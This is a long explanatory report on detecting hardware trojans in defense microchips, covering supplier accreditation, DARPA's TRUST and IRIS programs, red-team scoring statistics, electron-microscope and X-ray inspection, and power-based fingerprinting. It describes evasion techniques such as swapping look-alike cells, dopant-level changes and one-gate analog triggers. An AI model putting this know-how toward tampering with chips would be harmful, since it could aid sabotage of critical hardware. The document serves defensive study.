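For the most advanced chips, the department has turned to Intel. In 2024, it awarded the company $3 billion for a program called Secure Enclave, using money from the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American chip factories. *Intel Foundry completes US microelectronics prototype program* (Hsiao, July 2026) reports that Intel has finished a separate defense-backed prototype program tied to 18A, one of its most advanced manufacturing processes.

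Blessing warns that the department is again unprepared for a supplier to change its plans, as IBM and GlobalFoundries did. He thinks Intel may not stay committed to 18A in the long term and wants the military to prepare alternatives. DMEA took a step in that direction in July 2026, when it invited bids for a program worth up to $500 million that would give several foundries standing contracts. Bidders must run US factories that are already qualified for production (Jamison, 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*).

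The newest guidance addresses the gaps between accredited steps. On August 25, 2026, the NSA published a catalog of threats to ASICs and a first set of recommended protections. IC News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* describes 18 categories of attack, including compromised design software and third-party blocks. Rambus, which sells chip technology, explains that the guidance still requires accredited suppliers but calls for additional checks unless those suppliers do the whole project. The protections published so far cover the lowest level of assurance, meant for chips whose failure would reduce a government capability without removing an essential one.

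### What vetting can and cannot exclude

Vetting is most useful against outsiders. A secure site and a chain of custody make it harder for a stranger to alter a layout file or swap a batch of chips in transit. Secrecy also helps, because attackers who don't know what a chip does, or which weapon will contain it, will have trouble designing a useful payload or choosing a trigger they can set off in the field.

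Against insiders, vetting lowers the odds. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 200 people at a plant could alter a chip without being noticed, and that one person in 1,000 would do so for an adversary. The chance that the plant employs at least one such person is

1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

If background checks keep out nine in ten of these people, the chance falls to about 2%. If the buyer also inspected the chips with a Pd of 90%, the chance of an undetected alteration would be at most about 0.2%, provided the insider could not design the trojan to evade the inspection. This is the strongest argument for combining the two approaches, since they can fail for different reasons. But nobody has published real values for any of these numbers, and if the vetting fails, the chips will look the same as any others from the plant.

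Vetting the foundry does not protect against a trojan that is already in the design. If the Illinois group had sent its altered processor to an accredited foundry, honest, cleared workers would have manufactured shadow mode exactly as designed. Using an accredited design company reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the company still relies on outside software and third-party blocks.

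The GPS program tried to close this gap by contractually requiring its suppliers to hand over all their design information and let government laboratories examine it. Nondisclosure agreements and disputes over data rights hindered this. The files arrived without some critical third-party blocks, so the laboratories could not fully rebuild the design or verify it independently.

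## What did DARPA's detection programs measure and achieve?

Neither accreditation nor process data comes with a measured chance of catching a trojan. DARPA started a program called TRUST in Integrated Circuits in 2006 to measure that chance, and began hiring contractors in October 2007. Defense Industry Daily lists contracts totaling about $46 million. The University of Southern California (USC) had a $13 million contract to supply test articles, which are chips or designs with known, deliberately inserted changes. The defense company Raytheon had about $33 million over three phases for ways of protecting chips from such changes.

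In March 2007, Collins told a DARPA symposium to assume that the adversary was a state with a modern chip industry, skilled people and plenty of patience. Three engineers at Johns Hopkins University, Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), described the program's scoring in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*. They assumed that such an adversary could alter a chip and asked only whether anyone would detect it. They also refused to count a supplier's good record as evidence, because an adversary might leave many designs alone and alter only the one worth the risk of exposure. Trusted parties would have to examine every design afresh, using only data they had measured themselves, a standard that the factory records behind quantifiable assurance would not meet.

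### Who hid the changes and who looked for them

TRUST had three tasks. The first was to check that design software and third-party blocks had added nothing to an ASIC. The second was to check an ASIC made by an untrusted foundry. The third concerned FPGAs, especially the bitstream, the file that configures the chip's logic.

Collins listed the teams in his 2008 paper for DARPA. Raytheon and its partners worked on all three tasks, and Luna Innovations worked on FPGAs. A group from USC, Stanford, Argonne National Laboratory and the microscope maker Xradia tried X-ray imaging on finished chips. On the government's side, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory led a red team, which played the attacker, USC's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) made the test articles, and Johns Hopkins designed the metrics.

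Because of this division, the contractors did not evaluate their own work, although the separation was incomplete because USC ISI both made test articles and belonged to the X-ray group. ISI's list of projects describes its test-article group as a "black hat team" that developed benchmark trojans and analyzed what the defenders could do.

Collins thought the design task was perhaps the hardest. He suggested running a design through tools from different vendors and looking for significant differences in the output. This might expose a corrupt tool, but not a corrupt third-party block that was fed into all of them. For the foundry task, a team could take apart only one chip. It had to recover nine or more layers of features 90 nanometers wide or smaller, compare them with the layout, and then find a way to show that the remaining chips matched the one it had destroyed. FPGA users could not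 check a bitstream without relying on the vendor's own software.

### Why every change counted

DARPA scored searches for trojans by counting every difference from the trusted design, malicious or not. The program's web page, *TRUST*, presents this as a break with the traditional definition, in which the signal to detect is the trojan itself.

The rule spares examiners from judging intent and gives each test a clear answer, because the red team knows exactly which transistors it changed. Its weakness is that honest manufacturers also change designs. Foundries add small pieces of metal to empty areas and cut holes in wide wires so that polishing wears the surface evenly. Layout software inserts extra gates to strengthen signals and distribute the clock. Wilt and colleagues wanted comparison methods to ignore these expected differences, which gives an attacker a reason to disguise a trojan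 as one of them.

The scorers also needed a common unit. Comparing a layout with a finished chip produces a list of altered transistors and wires, which they could count directly. Someone examining a bitstream reports altered logic elements, and the scorers converted each into a number of transistors according to its function. The hardest case was a third-party block that arrives as a finished layout, because the only trusted reference is its specification. The contractor described how the block's behavior differed from the specification, and the scorers, who knew which layout changes were responsible, worked out the transistor count.

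### The targets

Tatum's 2015 thesis reproduces DARPA's figures for the three phases. The last two rows of the table follow from the others by arithmetic.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection probability (Pd), per altered transistor | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| False-alarm probability (Pfa), per unaltered transistor | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| Transistors on the chip | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
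| Time allowed | 480 hours | 240 hours | 120 hours |
| False alarms allowed per chip | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Transistors to examine per hour | about 210 | about 4,200 | about 420,000 |

These figures are targets, although Tatum calls them the results of a test on DARPA's 64-bit adder. He cites a DARPA briefing from 2007, months before the first contracts, and a test on an adder of 2,048 transistors cannot have produced a result for 50 million transistors. Wilt and colleagues list the first-phase figures as "go/no-go" milestones, the usual term for standards a project must meet to continue. In their version, the 80% applied only to ASIC designs, and the target for foundry and FPGA work was already 90%.

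The false-alarm limit became a thousand times stricter over the three phases, but the chips became 500 times bigger, so the number of false alarms allowed per chip only fell by half. A method that just met the final target would flag about 50 unaltered transistors on every clean chip. A buyer who rejected any chip with a flagged transistor would reject nearly all of them, so someone has to investigate the flags. The time limit allowed at most 120 hours for all the work, both human and machine.

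How much the 50 false alarms matter depends on the size of the trojan. The Illinois group's shadow mode, at four transistors per gate, would add about 5,400 transistors. A method with a Pd of 99% would flag about 5,350 of them, and false alarms would make up less than 1% of all flags. If the attacker had altered only two transistors, as in the adder example, 50 of the 52 flags would be false. Chips have also grown since DARPA set the targets. On a chip with 10 billion transistors, a Pfa of one in a million gives 10,000 false alarms.

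### From transistors to trojans

A Pd of 80% per transistor looks modest, but a defender can catch a trojan by finding any part of it. If a method misses each altered transistor with probability 1 − Pd, independently of the others, the chance that it misses all M of them is

(1 − Pd)ᴹ

With a Pd of 80% and a trojan of ten transistors, that is about one in ten million.

The weak point is the assumption that the measurements are independent. A method that cannot detect a certain kind of change will miss every transistor changed in that way, so its chance of missing the trojan will be close to 100%, however large the trojan is. In 2007, Collins listed both the independence of the measurements and the step from transistors to whole chips as unsolved technical challenges. Wilt and colleagues noted that multiplying the miss rates of two detection methods underestimates their combined miss rate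 if both tend to miss the same changes. They proposed using a Bayesian network, a statistical model that represents how the measurements depend on one another.

### How many altered transistors make a test?

A method that finds two altered transistors out of two may simply have been lucky. Wilt and colleagues calculated how many a test article must contain before a perfect score means something. Their formula amounts to assuming, before the test, that every value of Pd from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the method then finds all M altered transistors, the probability that its true Pd is below some value x is

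xᴹ⁺¹

For 21 altered transistors and x = 0.9, this is 0.9²², or 9.8%. Finding all 21 therefore shows a Pd of at least 90% with 90% confidence. With 20 transistors, the probability would be 10.9%, slightly above the 10% limit. The 80% target requires only 10 altered transistors, but the 99% target of the last phase requires 229, since 0.99²³⁰ is 9.9%. With a larger sample, a method can miss some altered transistors and still meet the target. For example, it has to find 913 out of 1,000 to show a Pd of 90%.

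False alarms need a similar margin. To show with 90% confidence that its probability of false alarm (Pfa) was below one in a thousand, a first-phase team could wrongly flag at most 87 of 100,000 transistors, rather than 100. In the last phase, the same confidence requirement lowers the limit from 50 to about 40.

These calculations favor methods that point to individual transistors. A method that gives one verdict for a whole chip, for instance from its power consumption, produces only one data point per chip, so Wilt and colleagues concluded that it would need many test chips to prove a low probability of false alarm (Pfa).

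The calculation is flawed for detection because it counts each altered transistor as a separate trial, although all of them may belong to one trojan. A trigger that recognizes a 64-bit value needs about 63 AND gates, or some 250 transistors, so a team that found this one trojan could formally claim a Pd of 99% with 90% confidence. To support the same claim about trojans, the team would need to find 229 separate ones without a miss. Finding ten out of ten would support a Pd of only about 81% at the same confidence.

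### What a score says about another adversary

Even 229 trojans would support the claim only for trojans like those the red team built. Suppose a method compares a chip's wiring with the layout but cannot detect changes in transistor size. If the red team always adds gates and wires, the method can find every change and be credited with a Pd of 99%. But its Pd is zero against an adversary who weakens a circuit by shrinking a few transistors. More tests with added gates and wires would reduce the statistical uncertainty without revealing this problem.

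A real adversary would look for that blind spot. They could learn which techniques the program was trying, including X-ray imaging, electron microscopy and electromagnetic probes, from Collins's paper, which DARPA cleared for public release. The ATTRITION study showed how well searching for blind spots works against logic tests, and there is no obvious reason it wouldn't also work against imaging.

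A red team can show that a method doesn't work. If Lincoln Laboratory's engineers could make a change that a contractor missed, a foreign intelligence service probably could too. A high score is therefore best read as an upper limit on how well the method would do against someone with more time to study it.

### What the TRUST teams published

Neither DARPA nor its contractors appear to have published the scores. The public documents do not give the Pd or Pfa that any team reached, the number and types of trojans in the test articles, or which trojans the teams missed. DARPA paid Raytheon for a second phase in December 2008 and a third in February 2010. Since the milestones were go/no-go, this suggests the agency was satisfied with the earlier work, but it could also have relaxed a target. The scores may be in restricted papers. GOMACTech, the government conference where Collins and the Johns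 Hopkins team presented in 2008, controls the circulation of any paper not marked for public release.

The fullest public account of a TRUST product is Luna's *The Integrity of FPGA Designs* (Graf, Harper and Lerner, 2012), which describes software called the Change Detection Platform. FPGA vendors do not document their bitstream formats well enough for a user to read the design inside. Luna's software converts the bitstream back into a netlist and looks for points that correspond to points in the designer's source code. It then compares the netlist with the source code by structure, by simulation and by mathematical proof. An analyst reviews whatever does not match. The software can also compare a third-party block with its vendor's simulation model, even if the vendor has scrambled the block to protect its secrets.

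Graf and colleagues say that this either provides a "formal mathematical guarantee" that the bitstream does what the source code describes and nothing else, or shows that it does not. They give no test scores. The guarantee also depends on the user already trusting the source code, and it covers the FPGA's configuration but not its silicon.

TRUST did not give the military a routine inspection service. In 2008, Collins wrote that the United States had no comprehensive program to certify that the chips going into its weapons were free of malicious circuits. DARPA's overview of the successor program contains almost the same sentence, as quoted in *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip*, an article for USC (Mankin, 2011).

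### An outside look at netlist matching

Tatum also looked for weaknesses in the approach. He drew three simple gates as both circuit diagrams and layouts, extracted a netlist from each version, and used a program to check whether the two netlists for each gate matched.

Some harmless differences caused a mismatch. Renaming one output pin from Y to Z made the program report that the gates differed, although the wiring was identical. The program also rejected a pair of exclusive-or gates that did the same job with different internal arrangements. Under DARPA's scoring, both would be false alarms.

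Other differences went unnoticed. Two gates matched even though their transistors differed in size. When Tatum made the wire between two inverters longer, wider, or both, the netlist stayed the same. The program also discarded parasitic capacitance, the unwanted storage of charge between neighboring parts of a circuit, which can slow its signals. He concluded that TRUST checked circuits only at the gate level and should also examine transistors.

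Tatum's results are weak evidence about TRUST. He ran a standard commercial tool from Cadence, a maker of chip-design software, on gates of a few transistors each. He had planned to try larger open-source designs, including a processor, but the software failed on the first of them, probably because his laboratory lacked the right library. The TRUST teams may not have had the same false alarms, because their techniques included Boolean equivalence checking, which compares what two circuits compute and so should accept two different designs of the same gate.

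The missed changes are more worrying because they involve details that a netlist leaves out, such as wire width. If a foundry thinned a wire so that it would burn out after a year, the chip could still pass this kind of comparison unless someone also measured the wire.

### IRIS: judging a chip without its design

In September 2010, DARPA invited bids for its next program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS), which covered early failure and chips whose design the buyer does not have. According to the program's web page, *IRIS*, one goal was to work out a chip's function without destroying it, given only limited specifications. That included analog chips, which handle continuously varying signals. DARPA also wanted to predict a chip's useful life from a small number of samples, using the physics of how chips age. For example, in electromigration, current gradually displaces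 the metal of a wire.

The first goal was harder than anything in TRUST, where examiners had some trusted description to compare with. Without a trusted design, they can't flag every change as suspicious, because they don't know what has changed. They have to reconstruct what the chip does and then decide whether it should do that. DARPA still asked for a way to determine "unambiguously" whether anyone had maliciously modified a chip.

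For FPGAs, Luna planned software that would divide the netlist into major functions from the top down and group individual gates into small functions from the bottom up, until the two descriptions met. Analysts would turn the datasheet, the maker's published description of the part, into statements that a computer could test against the result. Graf and colleagues were still developing the software in March 2012. They expected it to report how similar the design and the datasheet were, which is weaker than the proof they offered when the source code was available. A datasheet also leaves out many legitimate details, so a function missing from it need not be malicious.

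ISI again supplied the test articles, under contracts of $6.6 million and $8.4 million. Mankin reported that ISI planned about ten designs over three years. ISI researchers Draper and French described the work in a 2015 report, *IRIS (Integrity and Reliability in Integrated Circuits) Test Article Generation (ITAG)*, but its public abstract explains only why the government wanted test articles and why ISI was suited to making them.

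The known results of IRIS are mostly tools. *DARPA Technology Identifies Counterfeit Microelectronics* (DARPA, September 2014) announced that the research institute SRI International had given a scanning optical microscope to the Navy's laboratory in Crane, Indiana. The microscope scans a chip with a narrow infrared laser beam to reveal how it is built and how its transistors work, without damaging it. The laboratory's engineers would use it for forensic work, including on chips that police and customs officers had confiscated. DARPA said such tools could identify modifications but gave no figures for how often they did.

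That December, *DARPA Virtual Lab Advances DoD's Ability to Test Critical Microelectronics* (DARPA, 2014) described a shared computer system for Navy and Air Force investigators, and one case they had solved with ISI. The team traced a chip's erratic behavior to a specific design fault and corrected it by altering the circuit with a laser, which left the chip working and usable as evidence. Finding the fault was a real achievement, but it was a mistake rather than a trojan. The investigators also knew to look for a problem because the chip was behaving erratically, whereas a dormant trojan causes no such symptoms.

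In the same announcement, seven years after the first TRUST contracts, DARPA wrote that "few automated techniques today" could verify whether someone had compromised a chip's function during design or manufacture. IRIS continued for some years. The Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III* records a grant of $264,184 for a project that ran from April 2016 to May 2018. DARPA now lists IRIS as complete, and its public summary gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or count of the test chips that the teams judged correctly.

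## Can a finished chip be checked against its design?

DARPA never published its contractors' scores, but European researchers have since run a similar contest in public. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues photographed four finished chips and compared every standard cell with the layout. They assumed that the layout was trustworthy and that any tampering took place at the foundry or in transit. Their method destroys the chip. A buyer who wants to keep it can measure side channels, such as power use, speed or radio emission, but these measurements reveal much less.

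### Photographing the cells

A chip's transistors form a very thin layer between hundreds of micrometers of plain silicon below and a stack of metal wires above. Puschner and colleagues reached the transistors from the back of the chip. A computer-controlled milling machine removed most of the silicon, and choline hydroxide dissolved the rest. They then used a scanning electron microscope, which sweeps a beam of electrons across a surface and builds an image from the electrons that come back. Bright spots in these images are vias, the small metal plugs that connect the transistors to the wires above.

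The microscope took several thousand pictures, each overlapping its neighbors by 10%, and software stitched them together. Aligning the result with the layout was harder than the team had expected. Pictures taken from the back are mirror images, and small stitching errors had stretched the mosaic into a slight trapezoid, so the software had to correct for perspective as well as size and rotation. A speck of dust or a hair can also hide a whole row of cells on the chip with the smallest features, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* (2023).

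Once the picture lined up with the layout, the software used the layout to find each cell, cut out that piece of the picture and applied one of two tests. A filler cell, a blank that fills a gap between working cells, should contain no vias, so bright spots there suggest that someone has added logic. For a working cell, the software compared the picture with that of another cell of the same type on the same chip. A chip contains many copies of most cells, so the team did not need a second chip known to be clean.

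### Forty changes on four chips

One team member, Thorben Moos, had designed the four chips during his doctoral research and still had the files. The team could not add a trojan to existing chips, so he altered the layouts instead, which produces the same mismatch. He made ten changes at random positions in each layout, and his colleagues searched for them without knowing what or where they were. According to the record of the public dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, four of the ten changes involved filler cells and represented added logic, while the other six replaced one working cell with another.

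| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined | 2.09 mm² | 1.85 mm² | 1.05 mm² | 0.96 mm² |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False alarms | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Hours at the microscope | about 34 | about 23 | about 53 | about 36 |
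| Hours of computing | about 2 | about 3 | about 5 | about 4 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes, a detection probability (Pd) of 92.5%. By the calculation that the Johns Hopkins engineers proposed for TRUST, this shows a Pd of at least 84% with 90% confidence. There were 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one in 6,600, and dust or debris caused 161 of them. A person can dismiss most of the false alarms by looking at the picture. A member of the team told the trade-fair magazine COMPAMED that sorting out the few dozen false alarms on a typical larger chip was quick.

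For chips made at 40 nanometers and above, a university laboratory found every change in two or three days per chip, not counting sample preparation. These results are evidence against the Defense Science Board's 2005 view that reverse engineering could not reliably reveal alterations.

The trial was easier than a real inspection in several ways. The chips were small. At the speed the team achieved on the 28-nanometer chip, a 4-by-4-millimeter chip would take about 25 days at the microscope. In *EVHA*, Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues (2022) aimed to scan a 22-nanometer chip of that size in less than a day by scanning it all quickly at low resolution, then returning only to the places that matter. Even 22 nanometers is well behind the 12-nanometer process that DMEA accredited in 2023.

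The pictures also show only the lowest layer of the chip, so this comparison would miss an attack that rerouted wires higher up without changing any cells. To check the wiring, an examiner has to strip the metal layers one at a time and photograph each.

### Cells that look the same

All three misses were replaced cells on the 28-nanometer chip. Puschner and colleagues suspected that blurred pictures were the cause, but could not rule out that the cells themselves look more alike on newer chips. A better microscope, which COMPAMED's interviewee priced in the millions, would help only if blur is the cause.

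*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* answers much of the question using the same pictures. The study reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For every type of cell, it lined up 50 copies and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed nearly all the effects of dirt and noise. It then scored the similarity of two types as the share of their vias that coincide. If two cells have 16 vias between them and 12 coincide, the score is 0.75. Identical patterns score 1.

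The researchers first used these patterns to repeat the original search. Their software flags a cell only if another cell type fits the picture clearly better than the type named in the layout. A speck of dirt rarely causes a false alarm, because it makes the cell fit every type less well. The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three the first team had missed. It raised 30 false alarms on the 90-nanometer chip, 16 at 40 nanometers and 91 at 28 nanometers, but more than 5,000 at 65 nanometers, because the software mistook bright flaws in the pictures for vias.

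Detecting all 24 changes offers only limited reassurance, because the red team picked the replacement cells at random and an attacker would pick cells that look alike. When the researchers compared every pair of cells of the same width but with different functions, they found five pairs with identical via patterns on the 28-nanometer chip and one pair on each of the 90- and 40-nanometer chips. The 65-nanometer chip had none, although its most similar pair scored 0.97. Average similarity was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the newest.

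Nearly all the look-alikes are logical opposites. An inverter, for example, turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes it on unchanged, and at 28 nanometers some versions of the two have the same vias in the same places. To simulate an attacker swapping such cells, the researchers checked every copy of one type against the pattern of the other. Their method missed a large share of the swaps for the five identical pairs at 28 nanometers, but did much better on the remaining pairs. Sharper pictures of the same kind would not help with the identical pairs, because there is no difference between their patterns to see.

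The team tested whether such swaps could do real harm by exchanging a few look-alike cells in the layout of a small open-source processor. In simulation, the processor then treated every program as fully privileged. They never manufactured the chip. The trojan also had no trigger, so the first program to attempt something forbidden would have exposed it. They expect a trojan with a trigger to need many more swaps.

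The researchers propose that designers leave the look-alike cells out of the design and build the same functions from other cells. An attacker can still put an excluded cell into the layout, but it will no longer look like the cell it replaces, so the swap becomes visible. For the 28-nanometer library, this meant excluding nine types of cell. The resulting design was only 0.013% larger, used 0.022% more power, and had 0.047% worse timing. A designer has to check each cell library only once. The researchers also want foundries to make sure that no two types of cell in a library share a pattern.

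This works against an attacker who can only swap one library cell for another of the same size, which is the threat the study considered. Someone with access to the layout file could make such a swap, but a foundry that controls the manufacturing process has other options.

### Changes that leave every shape intact

One of those options involves dopants, the impurities that determine whether a region of silicon carries current by negative or positive charges. *Stealthy dopant-level hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014; results presented in 2013) showed that a foundry could permanently fix a gate's output or weaken a transistor by changing only the dopants. The wires and the outlines of the transistors stay exactly as drawn, so a picture that shows only shapes will match the layout. Some companies already use a similar technique to hide their designs from competitors who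 photograph the chips.

They applied the idea to a random-number generator based on the one in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. Computers use such generators to make cipher keys. Each number should have 2¹²⁸ possible values, but the altered generator had only 2ⁿ, where the attacker chooses n. If n were 32, someone who knew about the change could quickly try all 4.3 billion possibilities. The trojan is always active, yet the generator still passed its built-in test and the standard randomness tests published by the US standards institute NIST.

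Becker and colleagues thought it was impractical to check the dopants of millions of transistors, though they thought a dedicated laboratory might eventually manage it. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) replied within months in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*. They took a chip that used the commercial hiding technique and stripped it down to the contact layer, where the wires meet the transistors. Under an electron microscope, all four combinations of dopant and surrounding silicon looked different from one another. This is because the beam charges regions of the chip differently depending on what they connect to, which changes how bright they appear. Engineers use the same effect to find faults.

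Dopant trojans are therefore visible in principle, but looking for them takes more pictures. Sugawara and colleagues estimated that the contact layer needs up to 16 times as many as a metal layer. They examined a chip made for the purpose and did not search a large one for a few altered transistors. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* suggests that pictures of this kind might also distinguish some look-alike cells, but that consistent image quality across a whole chip would probably be expensive and difficult to achieve.

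### X-rays

X-ray tomography images a chip without stripping it. A computer combines X-ray views taken from many angles into a three-dimensional image, as in a medical CT scan. The sharpest results come from a variant called ptychography, in which the beam scans the chip in small, overlapping spots, a detector records how each spot scatters the X-rays, and software reconstructs the structure from those patterns. Metal wires stand out because they are much denser than silicon. Dopants make up such a small fraction of the atoms that they should hardly show.

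*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* notes that the methods with enough resolution have so far needed a synchrotron, a particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Holler and colleagues used the one at Switzerland's Paul Scherrer Institute. In 2017, they reached a resolution of 14.6 nanometers on a sample about 10 micrometers wide, cut from a chip. In 2019, they imaged part of a chip without cutting it, at 18.9 nanometers, taking about 60 hours for an area 40 micrometers across. Aidukas and colleagues, at the same institute, improved the resolution to about 4 nanometers in 2024, but again on a tiny piece cut from a chip.

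IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, ran a program called RAVEN (Rapid Analysis of Various Emerging Nanoelectronics) that aimed to image all the layers of a one-square-centimeter chip, with features as small as 10 nanometers, within 25 days. That is roughly 8,000 times faster than the 2019 experiment, at whose pace the same area would take more than 500 years. For now, X-rays are better suited to examining a small suspicious region, such as the circuit that stores a cipher key, than to searching a whole chip.

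### How many chips must a buyer destroy?

As long as a thorough inspection destroys the chip, the buyer can inspect only a sample and must assume that the other chips are the same. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends on how the attacker inserted the trojan. If a foundry alters the masks, every chip made from them contains the trojan, so inspecting one chip is enough to find it, provided the inspection can recognize the change.

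The sample has to be much larger if the attacker altered only some of the chips, or slipped a few altered ones into a shipment. Suppose that 1% of a very large batch are altered and that the inspection never misses. The chance of finding at least one altered chip among n is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If 1% of the chips were altered and the inspection recognized every altered chip, the buyer would have to destroy 299 randomly chosen chips to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was altered. At 40 hours per chip, the time the Bochum team needed for its 28-nanometer chip, one laboratory working around the clock would need 16 months. If the inspection recognized only half of the altered chips, the buyer would have to destroy 598.

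Military orders are often small, but sampling them still means destroying many chips. In a batch of 1,000 chips with ten altered, the buyer has to destroy 258 for the same 95% chance of finding an altered one. If the attacker altered only one chip, because it was going into a particular weapon, the buyer would have to destroy 950. Sampling therefore works well against careless or indiscriminate attackers but gives almost no protection against one who has chosen a single target.

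### Fingerprints from power and delay

The buyer can test every chip if the measurement leaves the chips intact. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) proposed the approach that most later work has followed. The tester first runs the same inputs through a few chips from the batch and records a side channel, such as power use, temperature or radio emission. The tester uses these records to build a statistical "fingerprint" of the chip family, which includes how much one chip normally differs from another. The laboratory then takes those few chips apart to make sure they are genuine. The tester then measures all the remaining chips and looks for any that do not fit the fingerprint.

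Taking a few chips apart should catch a change in the masks, while the measurements are meant to find altered chips that someone has mixed in with good ones.

Added gates affect the measurements even while a trojan is dormant. They leak a little current whenever the chip is on, and the trigger uses more power to monitor its inputs. They can also delay signals slightly, because each gate connected to an existing wire adds to the charge needed to switch that wire. A tester can measure the delay by raising the clock speed until the chip starts producing errors.

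In simulations, Agrawal and colleagues detected trojans between 0.01% and 0.1% of the size of the main circuit. The Illinois group's shadow mode, at 0.08%, would fall within that range. But the simulations used calculated power readings for fairly small circuits. Agrawal's team expected that finding still smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to how engineers design the chips.

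### Why normal variation hides a small circuit

No two chips from a factory are identical. Because of slight differences in layer thickness or transistor width, some chips are faster or use more power than others from the same wafer. A tester can average out random noise by repeating a measurement many times, but repetition doesn't remove these differences because they are part of the chip.

Suppose the power use of unaltered chips varies with a standard deviation of 5%, and shadow mode adds 0.08%. These numbers are invented but plausible. If the tester sets the alarm so that 1% of unaltered chips trip it, about 1.04% of altered chips will too, which makes the measurement nearly worthless.

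The tester can improve the odds of detection by making the trojan account for a larger share of the measured power. Suppose carefully chosen inputs activate only 1% of the chip, and that part contains the whole trojan. The trojan then accounts for about 7.5% of the power, and the chance of catching it rises to roughly 20%. Neighboring regions of a chip tend to vary together, so the tester can also use one region as the reference for the next. If that reduced the unexplained variation from 5% to 2%, the chance of catching the trojan would be about 92%.

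These figures make detection look easier than it is, because a dormant circuit's share of the power is smaller than its share of the gates. An attacker can also spread the trojan over several regions.

### A trojan of one gate

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) introduced the analog trigger described earlier, a small capacitor that slowly fills with charge, in *A2*. The capacitor and a few transistors fit into a single added gate and replace a digital counter with hundreds of gates. They built the trojan into a processor and had the chip manufactured. The attack worked, and ordinary test programs did not trigger it.

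In a processor the size of the one the Illinois group altered, one gate is less than a millionth of the circuit, well over a hundred times smaller than the smallest trojans in Agrawal's simulations. In the example above, even a tester who had isolated one-hundredth of the chip would be looking for a difference of about 0.006%. Yang and colleagues therefore showed that an attacker at the foundry can use a circuit too small for power measurements to find.

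An electron microscope is more likely to reveal A2, which still takes up space on the silicon. The Bochum team found all 16 of the cells that had been added to its four chips. Look-alike cells and dopant trojans are harder to find this way because they add nothing to the layout. The researchers compared the look-alikes only by eye and software, so it remains an open question whether those cells change the chip's power use enough to measure.

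Designers can also build a detector into the chip. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposed one for trojans like A2. Such a detector does not help with chips that already exist. A more basic weakness, as Becker and colleagues point out, is that a foundry that can alter the chip can also alter the detector.

### Recent measurements

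A University of Waterloo thesis, *Mitigating Hardware Trojan Risks in the Global IC Supply Chain*, tested built-in sensors on devices made with a 28-nanometer process. Each sensor is a ring oscillator, a loop of inverters that flips back and forth continuously. When nearby gates draw current, the local voltage drops a little and the loop slows down. The sensors separated all the altered devices from the clean ones without anyone activating the trojan. But the test used only one standard benchmark trojan, so it doesn't show how small a trojan the sensors could detect.

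The thesis also reports a test of the opposite strategy, feeding a device random inputs and monitoring its power use for signs of a trojan activating. An active trojan produced a clear signal, but random inputs were a hopeless way to find the trigger. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes a method with the same limitation, which looks for trojans in a chip's radio emissions without a clean chip for comparison. The method clearly separated normal operation from the activity of four different trojans in an encryption circuit, but only once they had been triggered.

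A laser can reveal dormant circuits more directly. *Trojan Awakener* (Krachenfels, 2021) describes shining one through the back of an FPGA. The reflected light depends on each transistor's electrical state, and normally only switching transistors show up. Slightly raising and lowering the supply voltage made idle ones show up too. This revealed small changes in the FPGA's logic and in the connections between its parts. An electron microscope could not have found these changes, because configuring an FPGA does not alter its physical structure. The paper also discusses using the technique on analog trojans in ASICs.

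Most other recent work feeds power measurements to neural networks. *Early Detection of Hardware Trojans Using Neural Controlled Differential Equations* (2026) still lists manufacturing variation and noise among the main obstacles. *PATCH-FFT* (2026) converts the power readings into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the power varies at each frequency. A trojan that leaks data by modulating a signal may leave a regular pattern in the spectrum that is hard to see in the raw readings. The method was right 90.94% of the time on average across eight such trojans, both dormant and active. But the researchers simulated the variation between chips, and real variation may be harder to handle.

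An accuracy of 91% is too low for deciding whether to accept a chip. Suppose the method is equally accurate on clean and altered chips, and a batch of 10,000 contains 100 altered ones. It would flag 91 of those and about 897 clean chips, so about nine in ten flags would be false. The flags would still help a laboratory choose which chips to examine under the microscope. For a 95% chance of finding a trojan, it would need to destroy 32 flagged chips, compared with 299 chips picked at random.

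## Can hidden logic be found without a trusted design?

Imaging and power measurements both need a trusted reference, such as a layout or a few chips that a laboratory has taken apart and cleared. The buyer of a third-party block has no such reference if the vendor inserted the trojan. To judge the circuit without one, the defender needs some idea of how malicious logic differs from legitimate logic.

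Most methods rely on the fact that a trojan must stay undetected while engineers test the design. They therefore treat logic that has little or no effect as suspicious. Legitimate circuits can have just as little effect, for instance if they handle a rare error, so an engineer has to check the logic these methods flag.

### Logic that a wire could replace

*Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base* (Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues, 2010) introduced unused circuit identification (UCI). The method is meant to catch logic hidden by a rogue designer or block vendor who cannot control the final tests, which a separate group of engineers typically runs.

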